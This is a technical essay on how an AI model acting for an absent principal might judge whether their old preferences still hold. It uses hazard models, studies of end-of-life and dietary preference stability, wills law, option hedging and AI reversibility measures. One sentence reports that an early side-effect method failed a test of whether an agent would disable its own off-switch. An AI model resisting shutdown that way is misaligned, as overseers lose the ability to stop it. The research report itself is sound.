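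Studies with long gaps between interviews would miss such a dip. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) questioned 85 older people in Granada twice, 18 months apart, and found that 86% had not changed their preferences. Time in hospital made no difference, perhaps because of the long gap, but illness and the death of a relative did affect preferences.

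Reviews disagree about how stable end-of-life preferences are. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences were stable in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Nine of the 24 looked at changes in health, which had no consistent link with changes in preference. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 more recent studies and described preferences as unstable, because in ten of those studies at least half of the patients changed their answers.

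Part of the disagreement comes from how unstable patients are counted. Murali and colleagues classed a patient as unstable after a single change at any point, and among the 15 better studies, each additional interview raised the share of unstable patients by about seven percentage points. Noise alone could produce that increase. If patients with fixed wishes gave an uncharacteristic answer to a yes-or-no question one time in ten, 18% would appear to change over two interviews and 52% over seven, which is also about seven points per interview.

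Real, lasting change should instead accumulate with time, but the length of follow-up had no detectable effect. That estimate is imprecise and compatible with an increase of up to about eight percentage points a year, so slow change is still possible. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, give a rough rate. Of 5,646 older Americans who reported more than once whether their living will limited treatment, 700 changed their answer at some point in eight years, or about 1.6% a year.

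Murali and colleagues found links between events and changes in preference within individual studies. In one, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. But poor well-being was associated with fewer changes of mind in one study and with a shift towards wanting to die in an institution in another, so an assistant could not use it as a general warning sign.

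There is only some evidence that an assistant can rely on a person's broad aims when their specific choices become doubtful. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks after an acute illness, and most consistently rated five of six aims, such as comfort and independence, as important. But the first questionnaire came after the illness, so the study can't show whether the illness had changed those aims. Murali and colleagues found no difference in how often patients changed broad goals and specific preferences.

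The lowest estimate comes from asking people directly. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) followed Dutch holders of advance directives for six years. Every 18 months, they asked those who had experienced an event, such as a change in health or the death of someone close, whether it had changed their end-of-life wishes. Between 97% and 98% said their wishes were the same or stronger. At most 1.6% in any group said their wishes had changed, and the rest were in doubt.

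If each event had a 1.6% chance of changing a preference, the chance of the preference surviving two events would be 97%, compared with 68% if each event had a 17.5% chance of changing it. The two studies differ in subject and participants, and their methods also err in opposite directions. Comparing two ratings counts every error as a change, whereas asking people whether they have changed misses any change they haven't noticed. People who have signed a directive may also be unusually settled in their views, or reluctant to admit doubt. Van Wijmen and colleagues put the question only to people who had experienced an event, so their study has no comparison group either.

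People revised their directives more often than they reported a change of mind. Among members of the Dutch right-to-die association who had experienced an event, 6% to 10% altered their directive or wrote a new one in each 18-month period. When the researchers accounted for other factors, only the death of a loved one was still associated with revision, with about 30% higher odds. Some of these revisions may have made an unchanged wish clearer or firmer, so an assistant that learns of a revision should read the new text before concluding that the principal wants something else.

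### Marriage and the law of wills

English law has a much blunter rule for wills. Under section 18 of the *Wills Act 1837*, marriage normally revokes a person's existing will. Section 19 forbids anyone to presume from any other change of circumstances that a person meant to revoke a will. In terms of the staircase, the Act sets the chance of change at 100% for most marriages and at zero for bankruptcy, illness or the birth of a child. American agency law instead leaves such judgements to the agent.

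Divorce has a narrower effect. The will remains valid, but it takes effect as if the former spouse had died, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2023). Only part of the old information is lost, as with the flat-hunter who suddenly needs a garden.

If the person doesn't make another will after a revocation, the estate passes under the intestacy rules, which give most or all of it to the new spouse. The law replaces the old estimate with a guess about what a married person would want. If wrongly revoking a will and wrongly keeping one were equally harmful, revocation would make sense whenever more than half of those who marry would prefer the intestacy rules to their old will. If wrongly revoking were twice as harmful, the share would have to exceed two thirds.

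The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) recommends abolishing the rule, which also applies to civil partnerships. It argues that marriage is now a smaller change for many couples because they have already lived together, and that people who marry late in life often still want their children to inherit. It also argues that keeping a will the person no longer wanted does less harm than it once did, because a surviving spouse can ask a court for reasonable provision from the estate. The summary gives no figure for how many people would prefer each outcome. It does report from the consultation that most people have never heard of the rule, so the people it harms are unlikely to make a new will to fix the problem.

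The Law Commission also worries about "predatory marriage", in which someone marries a vulnerable person for their money. The marriage revokes the victim's existing will, which might have left everything to their children, and the victim may be unable to make another because making a will requires more mental capacity than marrying does. An assistant that automatically discarded its estimate after certain events would have the same weakness, because anyone who could cause such an event, or fake the news of one, could erase the principal's instructions. The assistant should treat the news as a reason to check with the principal. If it can't, it should consider who would gain from the change.

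The Law Commission recommends judgement rather than a fixed rule for wills that fail the formal requirements. Courts could accept an informal record, such as a video, if they were satisfied that it showed the person's genuine intentions and that these remained unchanged until death. A court would then have to decide, as the assistant does, whether a particular person's wishes had changed, using whatever evidence there is about their life after they made the record.

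The *Wills Act 1837* also makes an exception that an assistant could copy. A will survives a marriage if it shows that the person expected to marry a particular partner and intended the will to remain in force. The assistant could ask in January whether the principal would still choose A after a move or new job they already expect. A clear answer would remove much, but not all, of the doubt that the event would otherwise cause. Murali and colleagues point to projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's present preferences will persist when health or emotions change, so a principal who says in January that nothing would change their mind may be mistaken.

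## Not knowing how fast preferences change

The jump curves so far treat the hazard as known, but research gives only a rough range. The General Social Survey suggests 3% to 6% a year for a typical opinion, and any one principal may change much faster or slower. An assistant should therefore draw a curve for each possible hazard and average the curves. A single curve drawn from the average hazard would understate how reliable an old estimate is after a long absence.

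### Averaging over possible hazards

To do this, the assistant needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes its beliefs before it has any evidence about this principal. The gamma distribution is convenient for hazards because it allows only positive values and gives a simple answer. It has a shape α and a rate β, and its density is

f(λ) = β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) / Γ(α),

where Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average hazard is α/β. For a given average, a larger α means that the assistant is surer of the hazard.

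Multiplying the density by the survival probability e^(−λt) only changes e^(−βλ) to e^(−(β+t)λ), so the integral is easy to work out:

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) f(λ) dλ = (β/(β + t))^α.

The effective hazard, the rate at which this average curve falls relative to its height, is α/(β + t). It starts at the average hazard and declines towards zero, so the average curve has a heavy tail even though every curve in the average is exponential.

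With α at 1 and β at ten years, the average hazard is 0.1 per year, as in the running example, and S(t) is 10/(10 + t). The January preference then survives with these probabilities:

| Absence | Hazard known to be 0.1 | Hazard unknown, average 0.1 | Hazard known to be 0.069 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| 4 years | 67% | 71% | 76% |
| 10 years | 37% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 years | 20% | 38% | 33% |
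| 50 years | 0.7% | 17% | 3.1% |

A simpler case shows why uncertainty about the hazard raises long-run survival when the average hazard stays the same. Suppose the hazard is either 0.02 or 0.18 per year, with equal probability. After ten years, the preference has an 82% chance of surviving at the low hazard and 17% at the high one, for an average of 49%. A hazard of exactly 0.1 gives 37%. The low hazard raises survival more than the high one lowers it, because survival can't fall below zero.

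The last column of the table is for a different comparison, which assumes the assistant knows that half of all such preferences last at least ten years. Compared with a single hazard that fits this fact, 0.069 per year, not knowing the hazard lowers confidence in the old answer for the first ten years and raises it afterwards. So whether uncertainty about the rate makes an old answer more trustworthy depends on what the assistant knows and how long the principal has been away.

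Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used uncertainty about the hazard to explain how people in experiments value future rewards. The value they place on a reward falls with delay in a way that fits a declining hazard, whereas a known, constant risk of losing the reward would make its value fall exponentially. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, explain that in Sozou's result an exponential prior with mean k gives the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt). This is the gamma curve with α = 1 and k = 1/β.

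People's stated confidence in a promise seems to follow a similar curve. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) asked 31 students how likely they were to receive promised money after delays of one week to 25 years. A hyperbola fitted their answers better than an exponential did. The money was imaginary, so we can't tell from this study whether the students' confidence was justified.

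### Differences between people and ignorance about one person

The gamma distribution can describe a population in which each person has a different hazard. Demographers call such models frailty models, following *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979), which showed that life tables underestimate how fast individuals age if they ignore differences in people's endowment for longevity. Vaupel and Yashin warn in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that policymakers can go wrong if they overlook that high-risk members leave a group early and treat the group's pattern as that of individuals. The same selection may affect written facts. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports falling hazards of change for all six kinds of Wikipedia content that it examined. The fall was steepest in the most volatile content, probably because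 editors have repeatedly approved whatever survives many edits.

The distribution can also describe ignorance about a single hazard. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, studies the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer left. He shows that this tendency arises when the hazard is constant but unknown, so it need not mean that things grow more robust with age, as many people take it to. Each year that a radioactive particle of unknown type goes without decaying is evidence that it belongs to a stable type, even though the particle itself doesn't become more stable. The effect can survive even if the hazard rises as a power of time, provided that its scale is uncertain and might be close to zero. It disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age.

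For one principal, both interpretations give the same curve, but they differ for an assistant that serves a thousand. If the thousand people have different hazards, drawn independently from the prior, about 500 of their preferences will survive ten years. If they all share one unknown hazard, the expected number is still 500, but with α at 1 and β at ten, every number from none to all of them is about equally likely. The assistant could then be wrong about nearly everyone at once. But a few check-ins would also teach it something about all thousand people, whereas it would have to learn independent hazards one person at a time.

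### What a check-in teaches

Unlike Ord's observer, who can see that the particle hasn't decayed, an assistant can't see whether an absent principal's preference has survived. Without news, silence is no evidence, so the assistant's belief about the hazard stays where it was in January. The effective hazard of 5% a year after ten years applies only to preferences that have survived. An assistant that treated silence as survival would be 98% confident in A after eleven years, when it should be 74% confident.

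A check-in can supply the missing evidence about the hazard λ. If the principal's answer shows that no jump happened during an absence of length T, the assistant multiplies its prior by e^(−λT), which gives another gamma distribution with the same α and with β increased by T. If the principal reports exactly one jump, the assistant also adds 1 to α.

Suppose the assistant asks again whenever its confidence in A falls to 90%. With q at one half, this happens when survival falls to 80%, after β(0.8^(−1/α) − 1) years. At the second check-in the principal reports one jump:

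| | α | β (years) | Average hazard | Time until the next check-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 10 | 10% | 2.5 years |
| First check-in, no jump | 1 | 12.5 | 8% | 3.1 years |
| Second check-in, one jump | 2 | 15.6 | 12.8% | 1.8 years |

If the second check-in had also found no jump, the next interval would have been 3.9 years. If the hazard had been known to be 0.1, every interval would have been 2.2 years. The earlier square-root rule also lengthens the interval after good news, but by 12% in the first round, compared with 25% under this rule.

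The principal may not remember how many times they changed their mind. If the assistant knows only that there was at least one jump, it has to allow for several. The average hazard after the second check-in is then 14.4%, and the next interval shrinks to about 1.6 years. The update also assumes that the principal's hazard stays the same when their preference changes. If each preference has its own hazard, the assistant should start again from the original prior after a jump.

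A reply of "still A" is weaker evidence than a repeated exact answer, because half of all jumps in the running example leave the principal on the same side. At the first check-in, it would lower the average hazard only from 10% to 9.1%. Errors in the answers also weaken the evidence, so the assistant should lengthen its intervals more slowly than the table suggests.

### Two dropout curves

The hazard of abandoning a vegetarian diet clearly falls the longer someone has kept to it. *Study of Current and Former Vegetarians and Vegans* (Asher, Green and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 11,399 Americans and identified 1,166 former and 221 current vegetarians or vegans, using lists of foods to exclude people who said they were vegetarian but ate meat. *Length of Adherence to Vegetarianism* (Smith, 2017) gives the number of former vegetarians by how long they had kept the diet.

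Together, these figures give a rough survival curve if current vegetarians count as people whose diet has lasted at least as long as they reported. Leaving out people who gave no duration, and assuming that the rest answered in completed months and years, the curve is:

| Period on the diet | Still on it at the end | Hazard per year during the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 months | 69% | 1.1 |
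| 4 months to 1 year | 52% | 0.45 |
| 1 to 3 years | 34% | 0.20 |
| 3 to 6 years | 25% | 0.10 |
| 6 to 11 years | 19% | 0.05 |

The hazard of giving up a vegetarian diet falls about twentyfold as people stay on it. A new vegetarian has roughly a one in four chance of keeping the diet for six years, while someone who has already kept it for six years has a 76% chance of keeping it for another five.

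A gamma mixture, in which hazards differ between people but each person's stays constant, fits every data point to within about one percentage point when α is 0.42 and β is three months. A Weibull curve with k at 0.43, in which each person becomes less likely to quit as time passes, fits to within about three percentage points. The data are too rough for this difference to show which model is right. Habit and selection probably both contribute.

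The curve also measures behaviour, which is not always what people want. Of the former vegetarians, 37% were interested in resuming a vegetarian or vegan diet, and about 30% had gone back to meat more than once. The survey recorded only the latest period on the diet and relied on memory. Smith found that 10 of 212 current vegetarians had given inconsistent answers. For example, a 39-year-old reported adopting the diet at 35 and keeping it for more than ten years.

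Rates also vary widely between populations. *Methods and participant characteristics in the Cancer Risk in Vegetarians Consortium* reports that 68% to 94% of vegetarians in British studies and one Indian study were still vegetarian when researchers surveyed them again. In a large Chinese study the figure was 19%. The studies used different questionnaires, so the true difference may be smaller, but an assistant that took its prior from the wrong population could badly misjudge how fast a user's preferences change.

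Records of customer subscriptions avoid the problem of memory and test whether a mixture can predict survival beyond the data. Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, followed two groups of subscribers to the same business for twelve years. In the "regular" group, 37% left in the first year, but only about 5% of those who remained left in the twelfth. Fader and Hardie fitted their models to the first seven years and predicted the twelfth:

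| Group | Still subscribed after 12 years | Error of an exponential curve | Error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 17.3% | 54% too low | 2% too high |
| High-end | 39.4% | 30% too low | 4% too high |

Their mixture model assumes that each customer's chance of cancelling stays the same from year to year but differs between customers, following a beta distribution. The beta suits yearly renewals as the gamma suits continuous time. The result is good evidence that an average rate can greatly understate how many commitments last, but weaker evidence that individual rates are constant. *"How to project customer retention" revisited* (Fader, Hardie and colleagues, 2018) extends the model to let each customer's chance of leaving rise or fall over time.

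### An unknown drift rate

Uncertainty about the rate also changes the drift curve. If the drift rate is known and the January answer is exact, the change after time t is normal with variance σ²t. Suppose instead that 1/σ² has a gamma distribution with shape ν/2 and rate νs²/2. The change is then a normal quantity divided by the square root of a gamma quantity. With the scaling used here, it follows s√t times a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. This is a symmetrical bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, and confidence in A is

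C(t) = F_ν(m/(s√t)),

where F_ν is the cumulative function of the Student-t distribution. The average drift rate is s²ν/(ν − 2) if ν is above 2. With ν at 4 and s² at 0.5, the average is 1 per year, as in the running example. The assistant then thinks it more likely than not that the drift rate is below 0.6, but gives it a 2.6% chance of being above 4. For a margin of 2, the chance that A is wrong is:

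| Absence | Drift rate known to be 1 | Drift rate unknown, average 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 in a trillion | 0.03% |
| 3 months | 0.003% | 0.24% |
| 6 months | 0.23% | 0.81% |
| 1 year | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 4 years | 16% | 12% |
| 16 years | 31% | 26% |

Most of the grace period depended on knowing the drift rate. If the assistant needs 99.9% confidence, it can wait five months before asking again when it knows the rate, but only eight weeks when it doesn't. Almost all the early risk comes from the small chance that this principal's preferences drift very fast. For short absences, the chance of error now grows with the square of time, which is still slower at first than under jumps, where it grows in proportion to time. After four years or more, uncertainty about the drift rate raises confidence in the old estimate, as uncertainty about the hazard did, because the principal's preferences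 may hardly drift at all.

The size of the effect depends on the prior. If σ² itself has an exponential distribution with mean 1, very high drift rates are less likely, and the chance of error after one month is 0.003%, a tenth of the figure in the table. That is still millions of times higher than when the drift rate is known.

Under drift, every exact answer gives information about the drift rate, even if the principal still prefers A. If the answer has moved by d after time T, the assistant adds one half to the shape parameter of its gamma distribution and d²/(2T) to the rate parameter. An answer of 2.1 after one year would lower the average drift rate from 1 to 0.67, while an answer of 0.5 would raise it to 1.4. The assistant must first allow for error in the answers, such as the effect of a bad mood, or it will overestimate the drift rate.

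### How far to trust the tail

The long-run gain in confidence comes from hazards near zero, which are the hardest to check. In the example with α at 1, the 17% chance of surviving fifty years comes mostly from the possibility that the hazard is below 2% a year. Priors with the same average hazard agree about the first year but differ greatly later on. The last column applies to the case where q is 0.3, so most people like the principal prefer B:

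| Prior with an average hazard of 0.1 | Survives 1 year | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | B becomes the better guess after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, α = 0.5 | 91% | 58% | 30% | 56 years |
| Gamma, α = 1 | 91% | 50% | 17% | 25 years |
| Gamma, α = 2 | 91% | 44% | 8% | 17 years |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.2 | 91% | 43% | 10% | 17 years |
| Known hazard | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 12.5 years |

An assistant could therefore follow a fifty-year-old instruction against the wishes of most similar people, only because it chose an α of 0.5 instead of 1. A few years of data would hardly help it choose between the two values.

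The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule that predicts how long something will last from its age alone. It gives the same curve as a gamma prior with α at 1 and β equal to the age, and the curve's heavy tail leaves a noticeable probability of very long durations. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* applies the rule to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, and gets a 1 in 20 chance that the journal will continue for more than another 2,337 years. The paper criticises this result as too much faith in the durability of human institutions.

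Smith's estimate of how long people stay vegetarian has a similar weakness. Her method doubles the time that current vegetarians report, so one person's 75 years becomes 150, which she acknowledges is unreasonable. Her 90% range for the average is 3.5 to 7.4 years, but capping the longest periods at 40 years would lower the estimate by more than a year.

Ord advises caution about extreme predictions because a new cause of failure may make very long survival much less likely than the formula predicts. He also shows that the tail of the survival curve eventually becomes exponential if the hazard is certain to exceed some minimum. A minimum is plausible for preferences because illness, bereavement or a change in the options can unsettle even a very steady person. Suppose the assistant sets it at 2% a year and gives the rest of the hazard an exponential prior with mean 8%, so that the average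 is still 10%. The chance that a preference survives ten years falls only from 50% to 45%, but the chance falls from 17% to 7% for fifty years and from 9% to 1.5% for a hundred.

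## Hedging and reversibility as two kinds of caution

An assistant that can neither reach its principal nor put off a decision can still be cautious in two ways. It can hedge by picking a plan that does tolerably well across a range of possible preferences, or it can act on the old estimate in a way that someone can later undo. Hedging is usually the better choice when preferences drift, and reversible action when they jump. If the principal's wishes haven't changed, either precaution serves them less well than simply acting on the old estimate.

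The case for hedging under drift runs as follows:

1. Small movements leave the preference near the old estimate more often than far from it.
2. A broader plan covers these nearby preferences at a modest cost.
3. The broader plan will therefore usually still be acceptable, even if nobody notices that the preference has moved.

The case for reversibility under jumps has different premises:

1. The old preference is probably intact, so a plan that fits it exactly is probably still right.
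2. If the preference has changed, it could now be almost anywhere, so a somewhat broader plan would cover few of the new possibilities.
3. A broader plan also gives up some benefit in the likely case that nothing has changed.
4. The assistant should therefore act fully on the old estimate and keep the act undoable, which limits the harm if there has been a jump.

Both arguments depend on what the plans cost, so they need numbers.

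### Three plans with the same variance

Suppose the assistant is choosing a pension fund, and the scale measures how much investment risk the principal wants. The January answer was exact. A perfectly matched fund is worth 1 to the principal, and a fund they would reject is worth 0. The assistant has three plans to choose from:

- The narrow plan is a fund that matches the January answer. It pays 1 if the preference is still within 1 unit of that answer, and otherwise 0.
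- The broad plan is a mixed fund. It pays 0.8 if the preference is within 3 units, and otherwise 0.
- The undoable plan is the matched fund with a right to switch out. The extra charge lowers its payoff to 0.95 if the fund is right. If it is wrong, the principal switches and ends up with 0.4.

Under drift, let the change since January be normally distributed with a variance of 3.6. Under jumps, let there be a 30% chance that the preference was redrawn, with the new value equally likely to fall anywhere within 6 units of the January answer. A redraw has a variance of 12, so the overall variance is also 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. With the running example's drift rate and hazard, both cases correspond to an absence of about 3.6 years.

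| | Drift | Jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Preference within 1 unit | 40% | 75% |
| Preference within 3 units | 89% | 85% |
| Value of the narrow plan | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Value of the broad plan | **0.71** | 0.68 |
| Value of the undoable plan | 0.62 | **0.81** |

Under jumps, for example, the preference is within 1 unit with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/12, or 0.75. The reversible plan is therefore worth 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.81. Tripling the plan's reach from 1 unit to 3 covers another 48% of cases under drift but another 10% under jumps.

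### When the advice changes

Changing one payoff at a time shows how secure each result is:

| What changes | Under drift, the broad plan stops being best | Under jumps, the undoable plan stops being best |
|---|---|---|
| Broad plan's payoff when it fits (0.8) | below 0.70 | above 0.96 |
| Payoff after undoing (0.4) | above 0.55 | below 0.15 |
| Undoable plan's payoff when right (0.95) | never, even at 1 | below 0.87 |
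| Broad plan's reach (3 units) | below 2.3 units | never, even if it covers every preference |

The result for jumps is more robust than the result for drift. An assistant that assumed drift would also choose the reversible plan if the broad plan were slightly less attractive or reversing a plan were slightly easier. An assistant that is unsure which model is right should choose the reversible plan unless it puts more than 60% probability on drift.

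The length of the absence matters as well. With the original payoffs, the best plans are:

| Absence | Drift | Jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 months | Narrow | Narrow |
| 5 to 10 months | Undoable | Narrow |
| 10 to 17 months | Broad | Narrow |
| 17 months to 9 years | Broad | Undoable |
| More than 9 years | Undoable | Undoable |

In the first few months, neither hedging nor reversibility is worthwhile. After nine years of drift, the range of likely preferences is so wide that even the broad plan fits only two thirds of the time, and the 0.4 gained from being able to undo a plan becomes worth more than the broad plan's extra coverage.

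The advice for jumps also depends on jumps being fairly rare, because the reversible plan's advantage comes from the high probability that nothing has changed. If the chance of a redraw were 70%, and each redraw fell within 3.9 units, the variance would still be 3.6, but the broad plan would do slightly better.

### Why traders cannot hedge against jumps

Finance has a precise version of the claim that hedging works only for small movements. A trader who has sold an option on a share can buy enough shares to gain as much on them as he loses on the option when the price rises slightly. The trader adjusts the holding as the price moves. Merton explains that if prices move continuously, the remaining risk shrinks to zero as the adjustments become more frequent. If prices can jump by unpredictable amounts, no combination of shares and options removes the risk, however quickly the trader reacts.

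This is because the option's value plotted against the share price is a curve, while the value of the shares is a straight line. The two almost coincide near the current price, but the gap between them grows roughly with the square of the price move, so a move ten times as large leaves a gap about a hundred times as large. Naik and Lee's *General Equilibrium Pricing of Options on the Market Portfolio with Discontinuous Returns* deals with the same obstacle for options on the whole market, which arbitrage cannot price if traders can use only the underlying asset and a riskless bond.

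A trader who holds shares and has sold options therefore does slightly better than expected most of the time, then takes a large loss when the price jumps. Merton stresses that underestimating the variance does not cause these losses, since no finite variance in the pricing formula would have protected the trader. A trader with the opposite position loses a little in quiet periods and gains a lot from a jump. An assistant that secures a right to undo is in much the same position as this second trader. It gives up 0.05 if nothing has changed and recovers 0.4 if the plan turns out to be wrong.

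Merton also mentions an exception, which is that a perfect hedge exists if the price moves only by jumps of a size known in advance. Hedging fails when nobody knows where a jump will land. If the assistant knew that a principal who liked the house at 22 degrees could only change to wanting 16, it might be able to prepare for both, perhaps by renting a house with separately heated rooms.

The parallel with finance is incomplete. A trader sees every price and can keep adjusting, but the assistant can't see its principal's preference, so its plan has to be broad enough from the start.

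### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists have studied irreversible decisions in business investment and land preservation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced quasi-option value, the benefit of being able to decide after learning more. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) derives it from a choice between developing a piece of land now and deciding later.

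Let B₁ be the later benefit if the land has been developed and B₀ the later benefit if it has not. Developing now is irreversible and yields B₁ whatever happens. An owner who waits can choose the better use after learning what each is worth, and so expects E[max(B₀, B₁)]. An owner who waits but ignores the chance to learn expects only the larger of the two averages. The difference is the quasi-option value:

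E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]).

The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is never negative, because in each case an informed choice is at least as good as one made in advance. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, but the OECD notes that it does require uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the assistant will never hear from its principal again, and can learn nothing about them from anyone else, keeping the choice open has no such value.

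Suppose the assistant could lock the principal's money into fund A permanently, and the harm from being in the wrong fund equals the strength of the preference for the other one. The quasi-option value is then the average strength of a preference for B at the principal's return, with zero for every case in which they still prefer A. For the running example, with a margin of 2 and redraws centred on zero, it is:

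| Principal returns after | Drift | Jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | practically 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 year | 0.008 | 0.076 |
| 4 years | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 16 years | 0.79 | 0.64 |

After a year, the freedom to switch is worth nine times as much under jumps as under drift. If locking the money in earned a bonus worth 0.05, an assistant should accept if it believed in drift but not if it believed in jumps. After sixteen years, the freedom to switch is worth more under drift, because preferences can drift without limit in this model.

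Fisher argues that quasi-option value is equivalent to the value of postponing an investment, as the economists Dixit and Pindyck define it. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if the choice stays open, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of keeping it open. In the example with jumps, the quasi-option value after a year is 0.076. Subtracting the lost bonus gives a net value of 0.026, which is the figure the assistant needs to decide.

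Arrow and Fisher deal with uncertainty about future benefits, whereas *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) deals with uncertainty about tastes. Kreps considers people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. They never consider a set worse than a smaller set it contains, and they may strictly prefer having both A and B available to having either alone. Kreps proves that such people choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. If the principal said in January that they wanted A but would pay to keep B available, that would be evidence that they expected their preference might change.

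But more options are not always better. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's theory to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves by limiting their options. A principal who is giving up smoking may want no cigarettes in the house, and an assistant that kept some in case the principal had a change of mind would harm them.

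### Measures of reversibility in AI research

AI researchers developed measures of reversibility to stop agents from causing unwanted side effects. They worried mainly that designers would specify the wrong goal, but an agent whose principal has changed their mind has a similar problem.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making possible states of the world harder to reach. If R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is

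d = (1/N) Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0),

where N is the number of states. The agent subtracts a multiple of d from its reward for the task. Suppose that the only states are five funds that could hold the principal's money, and that switching is normally free and instant. Moving the money into a fund that never releases it puts the other four out of reach, so d is 4/5. A move to a fund that the principal can leave freely has no penalty.

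A penalty for irreversible effects is more flexible than a ban because a large enough reward can outweigh it, so an agent can still break eggs to make an omelette. Relative reachability also distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, which a simple test of whether the agent can restore the starting state does not.

If the baseline is the starting state, an agent that tries to keep that state reachable has a reason to take sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. Similarly, an assistant that tried to preserve everything as it was in January might obstruct choices its principal has made since. Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive, but an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may then collect the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both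 problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. For each of several extra goals, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total reward the agent could expect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

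R is the reward for the agent's actual task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects, although the simplest version of the method still failed a test of whether the agent would disable its own off-switch. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later showed that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in larger environments.

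Protecting the assistant's ability to serve randomly chosen goals suits the jump model, in which the new preference may have little to do with the old one. Under drift, the assistant would do better to protect its ability to serve goals close to the current one. Krakovna and colleagues' general formula allows states or goals to be weighted differently, so the assistant could weight each by how likely its principal is to want it.

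*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents that use software tools into those that change nothing, those an agent can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for (such as cancelling a ticket for a fee) and those that are irreversible. The pension plan that can be undone is in the third group, since switching recovers only 0.4. In the paper's experiments, when users changed their instructions while an agent was working, going back only to the earliest conflicting step gave results about as good as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. These users told the agent about their changes, which an absent principal cannot do.

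Exact reversal may be uncommon in practice. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies 536 tools that agents can use, 203 of which do more than read information. It labels 31 of those 203 as exactly reversible and puts 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI help, the review lowered the reversibility rating of 67 and raised it for six.

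Waghmare and Sufi say a change can be exactly reversed only if the agent has a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A long absence threatens all three conditions, because records expire, permissions change and other people start to rely on the new arrangement. In tests where someone else had edited a file after the agent changed it, restoring the old copy erased the later edits.

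The agent can check for such problems before it acts. *POLAR* (2026) works out a sequence of recovery steps in advance so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. It also describes an earlier system, SagaLLM (2025), which plans compensating actions along with the task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends that an AI system do more to preserve a person's future options as its confidence in their preferences falls. The pension example suggests that confidence alone is a poor guide to when to preserve options. The right to switch is the better protection under jumps, even though the matched fund has a 75% chance of being right under jumps and only a 40% chance under drift.

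### Objections to compromise and to undoing

A principal who wanted a city flat in January and now wants a farmhouse may dislike a compromise, such as a house in the suburbs, as much as the flat. As with the house kept at 19 degrees, a midpoint makes sense only if the principal minds a moderate error much less than a large one. Otherwise, the broad plan's payoff of 0.8 is unrealistic, and if the payoff is below 0.70, the broad plan does worse than the reversible plan even under drift.

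Being able to undo a choice at low cost also helps under drift, so the two kinds of caution can be combined. Suppose the mixed fund came with a right to switch and then paid 0.75 within 3 units and 0.4 otherwise. Its value under drift would be 0.71, about the same as without the right. If the right cost any less than 0.05, the assistant should both hedge and keep the option to switch. Under jumps, this combined plan is worth 0.70, well below the 0.81 of the matched fund with a right to switch.

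Delay can be irreversible, because the landlord may let the flat to someone else while the assistant waits. Fisher's derivation assumes that the owner can still develop the land later, and attainable utility preservation never penalises doing nothing, so neither gives the right answer when an offer is about to expire. Paying a refundable deposit may then keep more options open than waiting would.

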